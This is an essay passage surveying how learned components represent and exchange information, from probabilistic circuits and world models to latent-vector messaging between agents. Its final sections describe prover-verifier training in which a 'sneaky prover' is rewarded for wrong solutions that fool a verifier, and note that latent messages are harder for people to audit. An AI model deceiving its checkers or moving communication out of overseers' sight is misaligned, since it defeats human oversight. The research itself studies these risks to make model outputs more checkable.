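The strongest practical objection is that a model whose structure allows exact answers may describe the world less accurately. Its exact answers can then be less useful than approximate answers from a more accurate model.

Probabilistic circuits predict text less accurately than Transformers. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on predicting the next piece of text and finds two causes for the gap. The first is that a circuit averages a limited number of basic distributions, and an average can't be sharper than the sharpest of them. For example, any weighted average of the distributions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) over three words gives the first word exactly 0.6. A Transformer adds scores on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling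 them. Doing this with the same two distributions gives the first word 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86.

An experiment tested this explanation by giving a Transformer-style output to a hidden Markov model, an older sequence model that is also a circuit, and a circuit-style output to a small Transformer. The logarithmic version did better in both cases, on all three datasets. The modified circuit roughly matched the two-layer Transformer on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection, but not on a larger set of Wikipedia text. The experiment didn't measure whether the modified circuit could still compute exact sums over missing variables. It probably can't, because those sums depend on the prediction being a weighted average.

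Researchers have also found ways to train larger circuits with less compute. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, replaced the dense connections between groups of units with structured, sparse ones. For groups of 262,144 units, this reduces connections from about 69 billion to about 270 million. They report the best results among tractable models on several image and text benchmarks. However, *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) notes that larger circuits often bring diminishing returns, and still describes matching deep generative models as a key research theme.

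A circuit can be useful without writing fluent text. Zhao and colleagues cite strong results in controlled text generation, compression and reinforcement learning, where programs repeatedly need conditional probabilities.

The second cause they identify, which is more serious for systems built from several models, is that a circuit's structure is the same for every input, whereas a Transformer can change which words influence one another from sentence to sentence. The gap in quality can shrink a lot when the dependencies in the data match the circuit's split, but circuits with one consistent split do much worse when dependencies differ between examples. Zhao and colleagues prove that decomposable circuits without this restriction can represent strictly more, but training them effectively remains an open problem. Apart from exceptions such as sums of decision trees, two circuits need consistent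 splits to be compatible, so the restriction that makes circuits easy to multiply also makes them worse at fitting varied data.

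## Choosing a representation for its intended use

No type of model can both support every query efficiently and fit every kind of data, so designers have to start with the queries the rest of the system will need.

A representation turns each situation s into a code φ(s), which may be a number, a list of facts or a latent vector. It treats two situations as the same if they get the same code. For a class of uses U, let u(s) be the right answer, in situation s, to the question that use u poses. The representation is sufficient for U if

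φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies u(s₁) = u(s₂), for every u in U

A representation can support a class of uses if situations with the same code never require different answers within that class. Some function can then compute every answer from the code. If two situations share a code but require different answers, no consumer relying on the code alone can be right about both, however much computing power it has.

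Suppose a robot's world model covers two rooms that are equally far from the exit. If the only task is to leave the building, the model can give both rooms the same code without loss. Now suppose one room holds a prize worth 10 and the other holds nothing. If the robot has visited both equally often, a model that merges them will predict 5 for each, and a planner that uses this model can only choose between the two at random. If a third room holds a prize worth 6, the planner will go there and miss the 10. More visits to the merged rooms won't help, because the average will still be 5.

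A representation can be sufficient even if extracting the information it contains takes a lot of computation. A raw camera picture may be sufficient for steering, but a steering program still can't use it. A designer therefore needs a code that distinguishes the relevant situations and lets the consumer get its answers with little computation.

### Which situations a planner can merge

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, have worked out in detail the consequences of merging. They describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of an action is the total reward expected after taking it, usually with later rewards counting for less.

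*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) groups earlier proposals for merging states under five schemes. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what each scheme guarantees. The table lists the schemes from strictest to loosest. Q-learning is a standard method that updates its estimate of an action's value after each step.

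| What merged states must share | Planning with the merged states | Q-learning with the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next-state probabilities | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action, if the best actions follow | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal choices, but the estimates may never settle |
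| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

The two rooms show why merging states that share a best action can fail, which is the surprising result in the last row. Once the robot is inside either room, the best action is to head for the exit with whatever it has found, so the loosest scheme merges the rooms. A robot already in a room still acts correctly, but a planner in the corridor has to compare the rooms, and the merged model gives both a value of 5. The scheme keeps enough information to choose an action in a state but not to evaluate the state, which a planner must do for every state it considers. The class of uses therefore has to include what a consumer needs to compute along the way as well as its final output.

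An example from Li, Walsh and Littman shows how much smaller a looser scheme can make a model. A robot moves on a small grid, and the state also includes a colour and a counter. The robot receives a penalty for changing either of them, and doing so never helps it reach the goal. The penalty for changing the colour is larger for some colours than for others, so a scheme that preserves the value of every action has to keep the colour. A scheme that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both. If the colour and counter each have 100 possible values, the full model has 10,000 states for each position, the first scheme has 100 and the second has 1. The second is the best choice for reaching the goal, but a program that needs the penalty for changing the colour can't get it from that model.

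Walsh and colleagues also propose a way to choose a representation for tasks that don't exist yet. Their algorithm solves a sample of related tasks, finds the features that matter in each, and keeps every feature that mattered in at least one. If the sample is large, planning with these features will be optimal in a new task from the same family, under any of the first four schemes. If the sample is small or the new task is unusual, the algorithm may have dropped a feature that the task needs.

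### Models that only have to get values right

State abstraction starts from a correct model and merges parts of it. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to learning a model. The usual method trains a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, but they argue that a model with limited capacity should be trained mainly for the calculations a planner will do with it.

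The basic calculation is the Bellman update. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, it computes

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

where A is the action the policy chooses, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same update for every policy in Π and every function in V.

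A value-equivalent model can be wrong about every event it predicts. Suppose a robot takes a lift that stops at floor 1 or floor 3 with equal probability. Floor 1 is worth 10, floor 2 is worth 5, and floor 3 is worth nothing, so the expected value of the ride is 5. A model in which the lift always stops at floor 2 also gives 5, although the lift never stops there. If the walk to the exit takes 1, 2 and 3 minutes from the three floors, the model also gives the correct expected walk of 2 minutes. But if the only charging point is on floor 2, the model gives a probability of 1 that the robot can recharge after the ride, when the true probability is 0.

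Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that is right for some functions is also right for every weighted sum of them. This explains the agreement about the walk, because the walking times are 3 minus a fifth of the floor's value, and every model gets a constant such as 3 right. The charging point can't be written in this way, so it is a new requirement.

Each independent function narrows the choice of models. With 10 states and 4 actions, a table of next-state probabilities has 360 numbers that can vary freely. If the policies cover all four actions, five independent functions leave at most 200 of these numbers free, and ten leave none, so only the true model is value equivalent. Therefore, if a family of models is too small to contain the true one, no member is exactly right for every policy and function.

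Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state. They tested models of limited capacity on two small grid games and cart-pole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. In all the grid-game comparisons that used true value functions, planning worked better with the value-equivalent models, and their advantage was largest when capacity was tightest. The experiments scored each model only on the task it was built for, so they show the benefit of specialising but not how much it might hurt performance on other tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a value-equivalent model as misspecified in a task-relevant way, since it stays right about values even where it is wrong about what the agent will observe.

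### MuZero's model on unfamiliar plans

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a 2020 program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. Its world model encodes the present state as a latent vector, then uses that vector and a candidate action to predict the next latent vector and the reward. It also estimates the value of each latent state and which actions are most worth trying. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and actions with targets from real games and from the program's own search. It does not require a latent vector to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen.

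*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's error also pushes the model towards value equivalence for the policy that collected the data. The result does not extend to other policies. This matters because a planner is useful mainly for finding a better policy than the current one.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how far the model can be trusted beyond that policy. They trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real game gave.

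Even for MuZero's own policy, the model's error was close to zero only over a few steps and grew steadily with more steps. The model also predicted rewards less accurately for action sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search will not find a good policy if the model gives it a low score.

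He et al. then tested planning directly. MuZero's search normally favours the actions that its policy network suggests. To isolate the model's contribution, the researchers removed this guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. Unguided search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In cart-pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the real rules. With the guidance restored, planning with the learned model did better than the policy network alone in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was far smaller than with the real rules. It brought no improvement in Breakout.

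The suggested actions therefore save time and also keep the search among plans for which the model is fairly accurate. This works well inside MuZero, but engineers who connected the world model to another planner would lose this protection, which is not part of any description of the model's inputs and outputs. A contract for such a model would have to specify the policies for which its predictions hold.

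These results don't prove that training on values was the cause. Any model is likely to be less accurate for actions that are rare in its training data, and He and colleagues did not test a model trained to predict pictures. They suspect that such a model might generalise better from little data because each picture contains more information than a reward. They also did not change the goal. A new goal, such as landing the spacecraft to the left of the flags, would be a harder test. MuZero's model predicts only the reward it was trained on and may have discarded information that the new reward depends on.

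### Deriving symbols from a robot's skills

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) first define the questions a representation must answer, then construct one that provably answers them.

In one example, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock. It has four skills: going to the key, picking it up, going to the lock, and opening the lock with the key. Each skill is a small control program with a set of states in which it can start and a condition for stopping. A planner that combines these skills needs only four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. These have 16 combinations. A 10-by-10 grid has 400 states if each state specifies the robot's square, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. A 1,000-by-1,000 grid has 4 million, and a real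 robot with cameras and joints has far more. The planner needs only the same four facts in every case because the skills handle the other details.

The first class of questions is about whether a given sequence of skills is certain to work. A program answers them by tracking the set of states the robot might be in. Suppose the robot can pick up the key from at most 30 centimetres away. If the skill of going to the key always ends within 20 centimetres of it, the robot can pick up the key from every possible end state, and the program moves on to the next step. If the skill can end as far as 50 centimetres away, the plan isn't certain to work and the program rejects it.

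On this account, a symbol is a name for a set of states, together with a test the robot can run to find out whether it is in that set. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez showed in an earlier paper, *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, that symbols for the preconditions and effects of the robot's skills are both necessary and sufficient for planning with them. A planner needs the preconditions to determine whether a skill will work. For example, it could not determine whether "pick up the key" would work if the representation gave the same code to a robot 20 centimetres from the key and one 50 centimetres away.

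A planner needs different symbols to determine how likely a plan is to succeed. If the robot stops within reach of the key 90% of the time, the plan isn't certain to work, but a planner may want to try it anyway. To calculate that 90%, the planner needs the probability of each end state. Konidaris and colleagues show that the symbols must then represent probability distributions over states instead of sets of states.

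This approach also avoids much of the trouble with labels. A learned symbol might be called "symbol 17", but it comes with a test on the robot's sensor readings, so the planner does not depend on the name being accurate. The test can still be wrong if the robot learned it from too few examples.

In a simulated playroom with a 33-dimensional state, the method produced a description in the planning language PDDL, which a standard planner used to find a plan in a few milliseconds. A physical robot learned symbols from three-dimensional scans, map locations and joint angles. One symbol indicated that a cupboard door was open, which the robot needed to determine whether it could pick up the bottle inside.

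The symbols work for any goal that the planner can express in terms of them, so they are much easier to reuse than a model trained on one reward. But they depend on existing skills, and building those is often the hard part of robotics. If engineers add a skill for opening drawers, the robot needs new symbols for it. The symbols also refer to states of one environment, so a robot in a new building will generally have to learn them again. Symbols that ignore colour also can't express a goal such as fetching the red key.

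### World models with physical variables

Another way to support many goals is to represent the quantities people normally use to state goals, such as position and speed. Peper and colleagues set out four principles for building world models that do this.

The first is to divide the latent vector into parts with separate purposes. For a car, one part might cover its own motion, another its interactions with other road users, and a third whatever else is relevant. The second is that the code should change in the right way when the picture changes. If f is a change to the picture, g is the matching change to the code and enc is the encoder, then

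enc(f(x)) = g(enc(x))

If an object moves by one metre, its encoded position should also change by one metre, but a change in lighting alone should not affect it.

The third principle is to use whatever training information is available, however coarse. Exact measurements are best, but knowing that the car was between 10 and 20 metres away, or that cars don't jump from place to place, also constrains the code. The fourth is to generate a predicted picture in several parts, with a separate small network for each, so that a verifier can deal with them one at a time.

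Peper and colleagues tested the principles on cart-pole and Lunar Lander, whose physical states are described by four and eight numbers. They report that each of the first three principles reduced the error in predicting future physical states. The baseline was already partly interpretable, because its training tied the first few of its 64 latent numbers to physical quantities. The comparison therefore shows that the principles improve a model that already has physical variables, but it doesn't show that having those variables makes a model more accurate.

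The results for the fourth principle are weaker. The table compares one picture generator with three smaller ones. SSIM measures how similar two pictures look, and identical pictures score 1.

| Task | Generator | Parameters | Mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Single | 200,259 | 0.029 | 0.997 |
| Cart-pole | Three parts | 144,665 | 0.052 | 0.996 |
| Lunar Lander | Single | 360,773 | 0.188 | 0.869 |
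| Lunar Lander | Three parts | 78,101 | 0.306 | 0.629 |

Peper and colleagues call the picture quality comparable, which is reasonable for the similarity score in cart-pole, but in Lunar Lander the similarity fell sharply. The error rose by 63% in one task and 81% in the other. The comparison also changes both the size of the generators and their input, since the smaller ones received the exact physical state and the single one received latent numbers without a physical meaning. The smaller networks should be easier to verify, but the reported results cover only their size and picture quality.

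A world model that predicts physical variables can support goals that nobody had in mind during training. If it predicts a spacecraft's position in metres, an engineer can write a reward for landing at any chosen spot, and a planner can use that reward without retraining the model. However, the engineer has to choose the variables, and this is much harder for a busy street than for cart-pole.

### World models written as programs

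A world model can also be ordinary code that computes the next state from the current state and an action. Language models have made this form more practical because they can write the code from a record of what happened. Earlier systems mostly handled simple environments with little randomness, and they relied on plenty of data and human-supplied goals.

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *One Life to Learn*, removed several of these advantages. Their system, OneLife, learns without rewards or instructions from a single run through a dangerous game. The game is a version of Crafter, which resembles Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies, which move partly at random.

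OneLife represents the game as a collection of small laws. Each law has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect on a few properties of the state. For example, a law about zombies might give a 60% chance that a nearby zombie moves up and a 20% chance that it moves left. A language model proposes the laws. Training then adjusts only the weights of the laws involved in what the agent observed, so a mistaken prediction about a zombie doesn't change the weights of the laws about crafting tools. An engineer can also correct one law without rewriting the others, which is much the same benefit that Parnas's information hiding provides.

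Khan and colleagues tested the learned model on 23 aspects of the game by having it rank the true next state among false alternatives. It scored 1 for placing the true state first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. OneLife beat an earlier program-writing system, PoE-World, on 16 of the 23. They also simulated different strategies inside the model and correctly identified the better ones in tasks with several steps. Because the model contains no reward, a planner can combine it with any goal that depends on properties in the game state.

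OneLife's main limitation is that it needs a structured description of the whole state, with every creature, object and position listed in named fields. The original game didn't provide one, so Khan and colleagues rebuilt it to expose a complete state with no hidden variables. A robot with a camera would need a perception network to fill in those fields. The reasoning-shortcut experiments showed that a network can fill in named fields wrongly and still produce the right final answers.

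The choice of programming language for a model can depend on what writes the model as well as what uses it. PDDL would have suited standard planners because it lists the preconditions and effects of every action. But descriptions of this game in PDDL became too large, and language models wrote PDDL's probabilistic version much less reliably than Python, probably because they had seen fewer examples of it. The drawback of Python is that a planner can run the code forward but has no general way to work backward from a goal to the actions that would achieve it.

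### When nobody knows the future uses

All these methods assume that designers know something about how other components will use a model, but often they don't. A company may train a perception network this year and later connect it to products it hasn't planned yet. It may seem better to train one large model on as much data as possible, let it form its own latent vectors, and train a small network for each new component to extract the information it needs.

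Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Research on World Models Is Not Merely Injecting World Knowledge*, argue that adding knowledge to models one task at a time has produced a collection of narrow systems, and they call for a unified framework that combines perception, reasoning, memory and generation. They favour text for some of the reasoning because people can follow and check it. But they warn that text may lose continuous physical detail, for which reasoning in a shared latent space may be more appropriate. Their examples of current failures include a model that counts five fingers on a six-fingered hand. Such failures are a good reason to doubt existing systems, but they don't show that a shared latent space would serve uses outside its training.

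According to the theory of value equivalence, only the true model is exactly right for all policies and all functions, so a network too small to represent its environment perfectly must be wrong about something. Its training data and objective determine which things it gets wrong. A "general-purpose" network is therefore one suited to uses that resemble its training, which for a very large model may cover most of what people want. The theorem concerns exact answers, and an approximate answer is often good enough.

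A general latent vector may well be the best choice for a consumer that tolerates occasional errors. A warehouse operator who wants to sort parcels by a new property can label some pictures, train a small output network and measure its error rate. This takes less work than designing a new representation, and the latent vector may retain details no engineer would have thought to name.

The objection is much weaker when the consumer needs a proof or an exact probability, because a small output network doesn't bound every error or have the structure that exact inference requires. Each new consumer also needs its own labelled examples, and its output network may need retraining whenever the main model changes.

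A standard interface isn't enough to show whether a representation suits its intended use. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for researchers who study the insides of world models. Every model must provide four operations: encode an observation, advance the state, supply an initial state, and sample a latent vector. It must also declare which of five optional outputs it has, such as a predicted picture or a predicted reward. I-JEPA, for example, predicts latent vectors for parts of an image and has no reward output, so software can check its declaration and skip any analysis that needs one. But the declaration doesn't specify what any number in the latent vector means or for which plans a predicted reward is accurate.

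Engineers can also usually predict some future uses. For a taxiing aircraft, they will almost certainly want its position in metres. A sensible compromise is to name the quantities that are likely to matter and leave the rest latent, much as Peper and colleagues keep part of the code for other relevant features. If engineers also keep the original recordings, they can train another named output when someone needs it.

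### Matching uses to forms

The table lists five common uses, what each requires from a model, and forms that can meet the requirement.

| Use | Properties it needs | Forms that can supply them |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed task | Different codes for states that differ in value; accuracy on the plans the consumer will try | Latent models trained on values, merged states |
| Many tasks | Different codes for states that differ for any of the goals; variables in which new goals can be written | Symbols derived from skills, physical variables, programs over a structured state |
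| Proof | Outputs in the terms of the specification; an error bound for every permitted input; a structure the verifier can analyse | Physical variables with a contract, small or specially trained networks, decision trees |
| Exact inference | Structural restrictions that make the required queries fast; an agreed split if models must be multiplied | Decision diagrams, probabilistic circuits |
| Human review | Few enough parts to read, with names that someone has checked against the world | Short rule lists and trees, programs made of small laws |

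Many modules belong in more than one row. The runway network has one fixed task, supporting steering, and a latent vector would be enough for that. But its makers also want a proof, and an investigator may later need to read the flight recorder. Both uses require an offset in metres and a heading in degrees, which the steering controller can use as well. The network's internal layers can encode the picture in any way that works. If an airport later wants the probability that the runway is icy when some weather readings are missing, engineers can compute it with a separate probabilistic circuit instead of rebuilding the camera network.

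## Readable messages or internal vectors between learned components

The runway controller is a formula that people wrote, so its designers had to know what the network's two numbers meant. If another learned model receives the outputs, nobody needs to know what they mean, because that model can be trained to use outputs that no person can read. A language model can also work from ordinary prose, which few conventional programs can do.

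At an airport, one language model might read reports from ground crews while another plans the order in which aircraft taxi. The first model could send the second a sentence, such as "The surface near the second turn-off may be icy, but the crew weren't sure." It could also send a form with fields for the location, surface condition and time, or pass on the numbers in its internal layers directly.

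| Link | What a person can read | What a simple program can check | If someone replaces a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | The whole message | Very little | The new model can usually use the same language |
| Typed data | The whole message, if the fields have clear names | Fields, types and permitted values | The link still works if the new model gives each field the same meaning |
| Latent vectors | Nothing directly | The number and size of the vectors | Someone usually has to build or train a new connection |

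### How a schema constrains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate routine picks one. Schema-constrained generation adds a program that tracks the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For example, if the schema requires a number at some point, the model can't write a letter there.

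The model's answer always fits the schema unless it reaches its length limit before finishing. But the constraint can change which valid answer the model gives. Suppose a crew reports ice on runway 09, but the schema permits only the locations "runway 27" and "taxiway B" because someone forgot to add runway 09. Treat each word or number as one token. Without the schema, the model would begin with "runway" 90% of the time and "taxiway" 10% of the time. After "runway", it would write "09" 99% of the time and "27" 1% of the time. After "taxiway", it would always write "B".

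Without the constraint, the model's probability for "runway 27" is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, against 0.1 for "taxiway B". Under the constraint, both first words can still lead to a valid answer, so "runway" keeps its probability of 0.9. Only "27" is permitted after "runway", so the model outputs "runway 27" nine times out of ten, even though "taxiway B" was about 11 times as likely without the constraint, and the planner closes the wrong runway.

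A program could instead let the model write freely and discard every invalid answer. That would preserve the model's relative probabilities for the two permitted locations, but it would discard about 89% of the attempts, and "taxiway B" is also wrong. If the schema leaves out the true answer, no generation method can produce it. Adding "other" and "unknown" to the permitted values would help here, though the model could still pick a wrong value.

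Formatting failures are common enough to make the constraint worthwhile. *MASLab* (2025), which presents shared code for testing systems of several language models, examined one such system, AgentVerse, running on a 14-billion-parameter model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of its failures came from output in the wrong format, and the rest were wrong answers. Format errors accounted for 53% and about 22% of failures on two other test sets. Constrained generation should prevent most formatting failures, but it doesn't correct wrong answers.

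### Failures between agents

An agent here is a language model given instructions and a role, such as "planner" or "critic". Agents that work together in a system usually exchange messages as text. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a taxonomy of failures in seven popular systems with the help of six expert annotators. Across 1,642 recorded runs, they classed 32.3% of the failures as misalignment between agents. On a subset of 210 runs, the share was 36.9%.

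This category includes agents that restart a conversation, ignore what another agent has told them, or go ahead without asking for a missing detail. It also includes cases in which an agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning, which make up 13.2 of the 32.3 percentage points. A single model working alone can make that mistake, so about 19% of the failures are strictly between agents.

Cemri and colleagues also report that standard message formats often don't fix these failures. If the airport's planner needs data on which end of a taxiway is icy but doesn't request it, every message it sends may still follow the format. A required field for the exact location would prevent this failure, but only if the schema's designer knew in advance that the planner would need it.

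The kinds of failure also depend on what the agents share. Cemri and colleagues studied systems with a common workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that keep their information private and may work for different parties. Three of the failure types on Cemri and colleagues' list, including lost conversation history, don't arise there because each agent keeps its own record. Other types are not on that list, such as when an agent has a useful ability that the others never discover.

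These shares don't measure how much better a system would work if its agents communicated perfectly. A failed run may have several causes, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per run. The paper also covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. Agents ignoring one another in 30% of failed runs would matter much less if they also did so in 30% of successful ones.

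### Passing vectors between models

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cache-to-Cache* that text itself limits communication between models, because a model has to compress a rich internal state into a string of words, the words may be ambiguous, and writing them one at a time is slow. In their example, a model that writes code tells a second model where to insert text on a web page. The instruction doesn't make clear that a certain mark separates paragraphs, so the second model puts the text in the wrong place.

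Their alternative uses the KV cache, which language models already keep. As a model reads, each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The model looks these up when it processes later tokens, so it doesn't have to read the whole text again.

In Cache-to-Cache, two models read the same question, and each builds its own cache. A small network called a fuser takes both caches, translates the first model's numbers into a form that suits the second, and adds the result to the second model's cache. A switch for each layer determines whether the fuser adds anything. The second model then answers from the altered cache. Training changes only the fuser and leaves both language models fixed.

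In the main tests, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of three other models. Average scores were 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher when the help came through the cache than when it came as text. The cache method was also faster. With one helper, answering took 445 milliseconds through the cache, including 90 for the fuser, compared with 1,596 milliseconds through text, including 1,312 for the helper to write its 80-token message.

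Communicating through text worked especially badly when the helper model had not learned to follow instructions. Its messages were long and slow to write, and it scored below 6% when answering alone. When the models communicated through the cache instead, the second model could still benefit from what the helper knew, and it answered in under half a second rather than several seconds.

Other comparisons in the same paper show where the accuracy came from. The table gives averages over the four question sets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the helper.

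| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering model alone | 37.0% |
| Answering model after further training | 41.5% |
| Text from the helper | 42.6% |
| Cache from a copy of the answering model | 46.4% |
| Cache from the helper | 48.0% |

Combining the answering model's cache with that of a copy of itself produced most of the gain, even though the copy has no knowledge that the original lacks. Using a different model instead added only about 1.6 points. The fuser was also trained on 500,000 examples, while the text arrangement relied on prompts. The comparison therefore favours the vectors, and some of their advantage over text may come from the training.

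The vectors also don't work as a standalone message. When Fu and colleagues replaced the second model's cache with the translated one instead of adding to it, accuracy fell to 20.7%, well below the model's score without help.

#### Agents that reason without writing

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) also removes text from the agents' reasoning. Normally, a language model turns its final internal vector into a token and uses that token as its next input. In the paper's system, LatentMAS, the model instead multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it resemble ordinary input, and uses the result. Accuracy was highest with about 40 to 80 such steps. Each agent then passes its whole KV cache to the next, which places it in front of its own, and only the last agent generates text.

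LatentMAS requires no training. In tests on nine sets of questions, it improved accuracy over a single model by an average of 14.6% when the agents worked in sequence and 13.3% when several specialists reported to a summariser. Most of that improvement came from having several agents, as the improvements over the same agents exchanging text were 2.8% and 4.6%. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% with text and 56.7% with vectors, a difference of one problem.

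The reductions in tokens and running time are much clearer than the gain in accuracy. The agents wrote 70.8% fewer tokens in the sequential arrangement and 83.7% fewer in the other, and both ran at least four times as fast. A company that pays for every second of computing time may find that reason enough to use vectors, even if accuracy stays the same.

Zou and colleagues also calculate that text would need at least 236 tokens to carry everything in one latent step of a 4-billion-parameter model. The calculation assumes that models store information linearly, which Sutter and colleagues give reason to doubt in some cases. It also counts everything the vector could hold, whether or not the next agent needs it.

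### What people lose when the text disappears

In a text-based system with a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, an engineer can read the messages in order and find the first one that contains a mistake. In LatentMAS, the agents pass a cache to each other instead, and only the solver produces text. Zou and colleagues describe this transfer as lossless. That is true for the next agent, because receiving the cache is equivalent to receiving the earlier agent's outputs directly, but an engineer who opens the cache sees only numbers.

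A "debug mode" converts the latent steps into readable text. This could help an engineer find a fault, but the next agent acts on the vectors, not the text, so Rudin's objection to explanations that approximate a model applies. If the conversion drops a detail, the engineer may wrongly rule out the agent that caused the failure.

In Cache-to-Cache, Fu and colleagues found cases where the helper model had misunderstood the question and its cache led the second model to a wrong answer. A helper that writes text can also cause such errors, but a person can read its message. They list the absence of explicit text as a possible privacy benefit, because the exchange exposes less of the content, but this also makes the exchange harder to audit.

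Vectors also make it harder to replace a model. LatentMAS joins caches layer by layer, so the agents' layers have to match, and each system in the tests used one underlying model for every role. Cache-to-Cache works between different families of models, but it needs a separate fuser for each direction between each pair. If ten models all exchanged caches, engineers would need 10 × 9 = 90 fusers. Retraining any of the ten could change the cache values its fusers were fitted to. This is the entanglement problem again, but here no one can diagnose it by reading the messages.

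A shared code would reduce this work. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes attempts to learn one latent space for several models without changing the models. Each model would need one translator into the shared space and one out of it, so ten models would need 20 translators. A stable shared code might also be easier to inspect than 90 private ones, because anyone who worked out its format could apply that knowledge to every link. But the models would share only a format, and someone would still have to work out what the numbers in it mean.

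### When text is readable to a machine but not to people

Even when components exchange messages in text, people may not be able to follow them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judging the solutions became slower and less accurate.

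The researchers then tested whether training a model to write for a weaker machine would also make its solutions easier for people to check. They call a solution's author the prover and its judge the verifier. A prover is checkable by a verifier if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a similar prover that is trying to deceive it.

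Real models can only approximate these conditions. In each round of training, a small verifier first learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains in two roles. As a helpful prover, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a sneaky prover, for incorrect solutions that convince it. The next round's verifier learns from both kinds of solution, so the sneaky prover's earlier tricks become less likely to work again.

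Kirchner and colleagues found that making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check. They asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and far more of them were correct.

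This benefit depended on the verifier's size. Training worked well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. The human data for the equal-sized case come from a pilot study with a flawed design, and different training settings might have given better results at both extremes.

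If the pattern holds, training similar agents to write messages that the others can use would do little to make those messages readable to people. The agents in LatentMAS, for example, are copies of one model, so each has a reader as capable as itself. Making their messages readable to people might require including a much weaker reader in the training.

Even a suitable small verifier can accept solutions that a person with a basic grasp of arithmetic would reject within seconds. In one problem, each tree gives 75 pieces of firewood, and a man burns 5 pieces a day from the start of November to the end of February. He needs 120 × 5 / 75 = 8 trees. A sneaky solution from late in training contained the steps 28 − 11 = 14 and 70 / 75 = 16.67, and gave 17 as the answer. The verifier gave it a high score.

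#### Separating the solution from its explanation

Making solutions checkable also lowered accuracy. The checkable prover was right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax and suggest that a second model could avoid it by rewriting the first one's solutions.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver for accuracy and then left it unchanged. They trained a separate translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them, while keeping the same final answers. On a set of 1,024 problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%. Their own version of the earlier method, in which one model both solves the problems and makes the solutions checkable, scored 22.3%.

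The last figure probably overstates the tax, because it is much worse than Kirchner and colleagues' result. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused part of the loss. They did not test the translations on people. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging, but evidence that a layout works better for a small verifier doesn't show that it would help people catch more errors.

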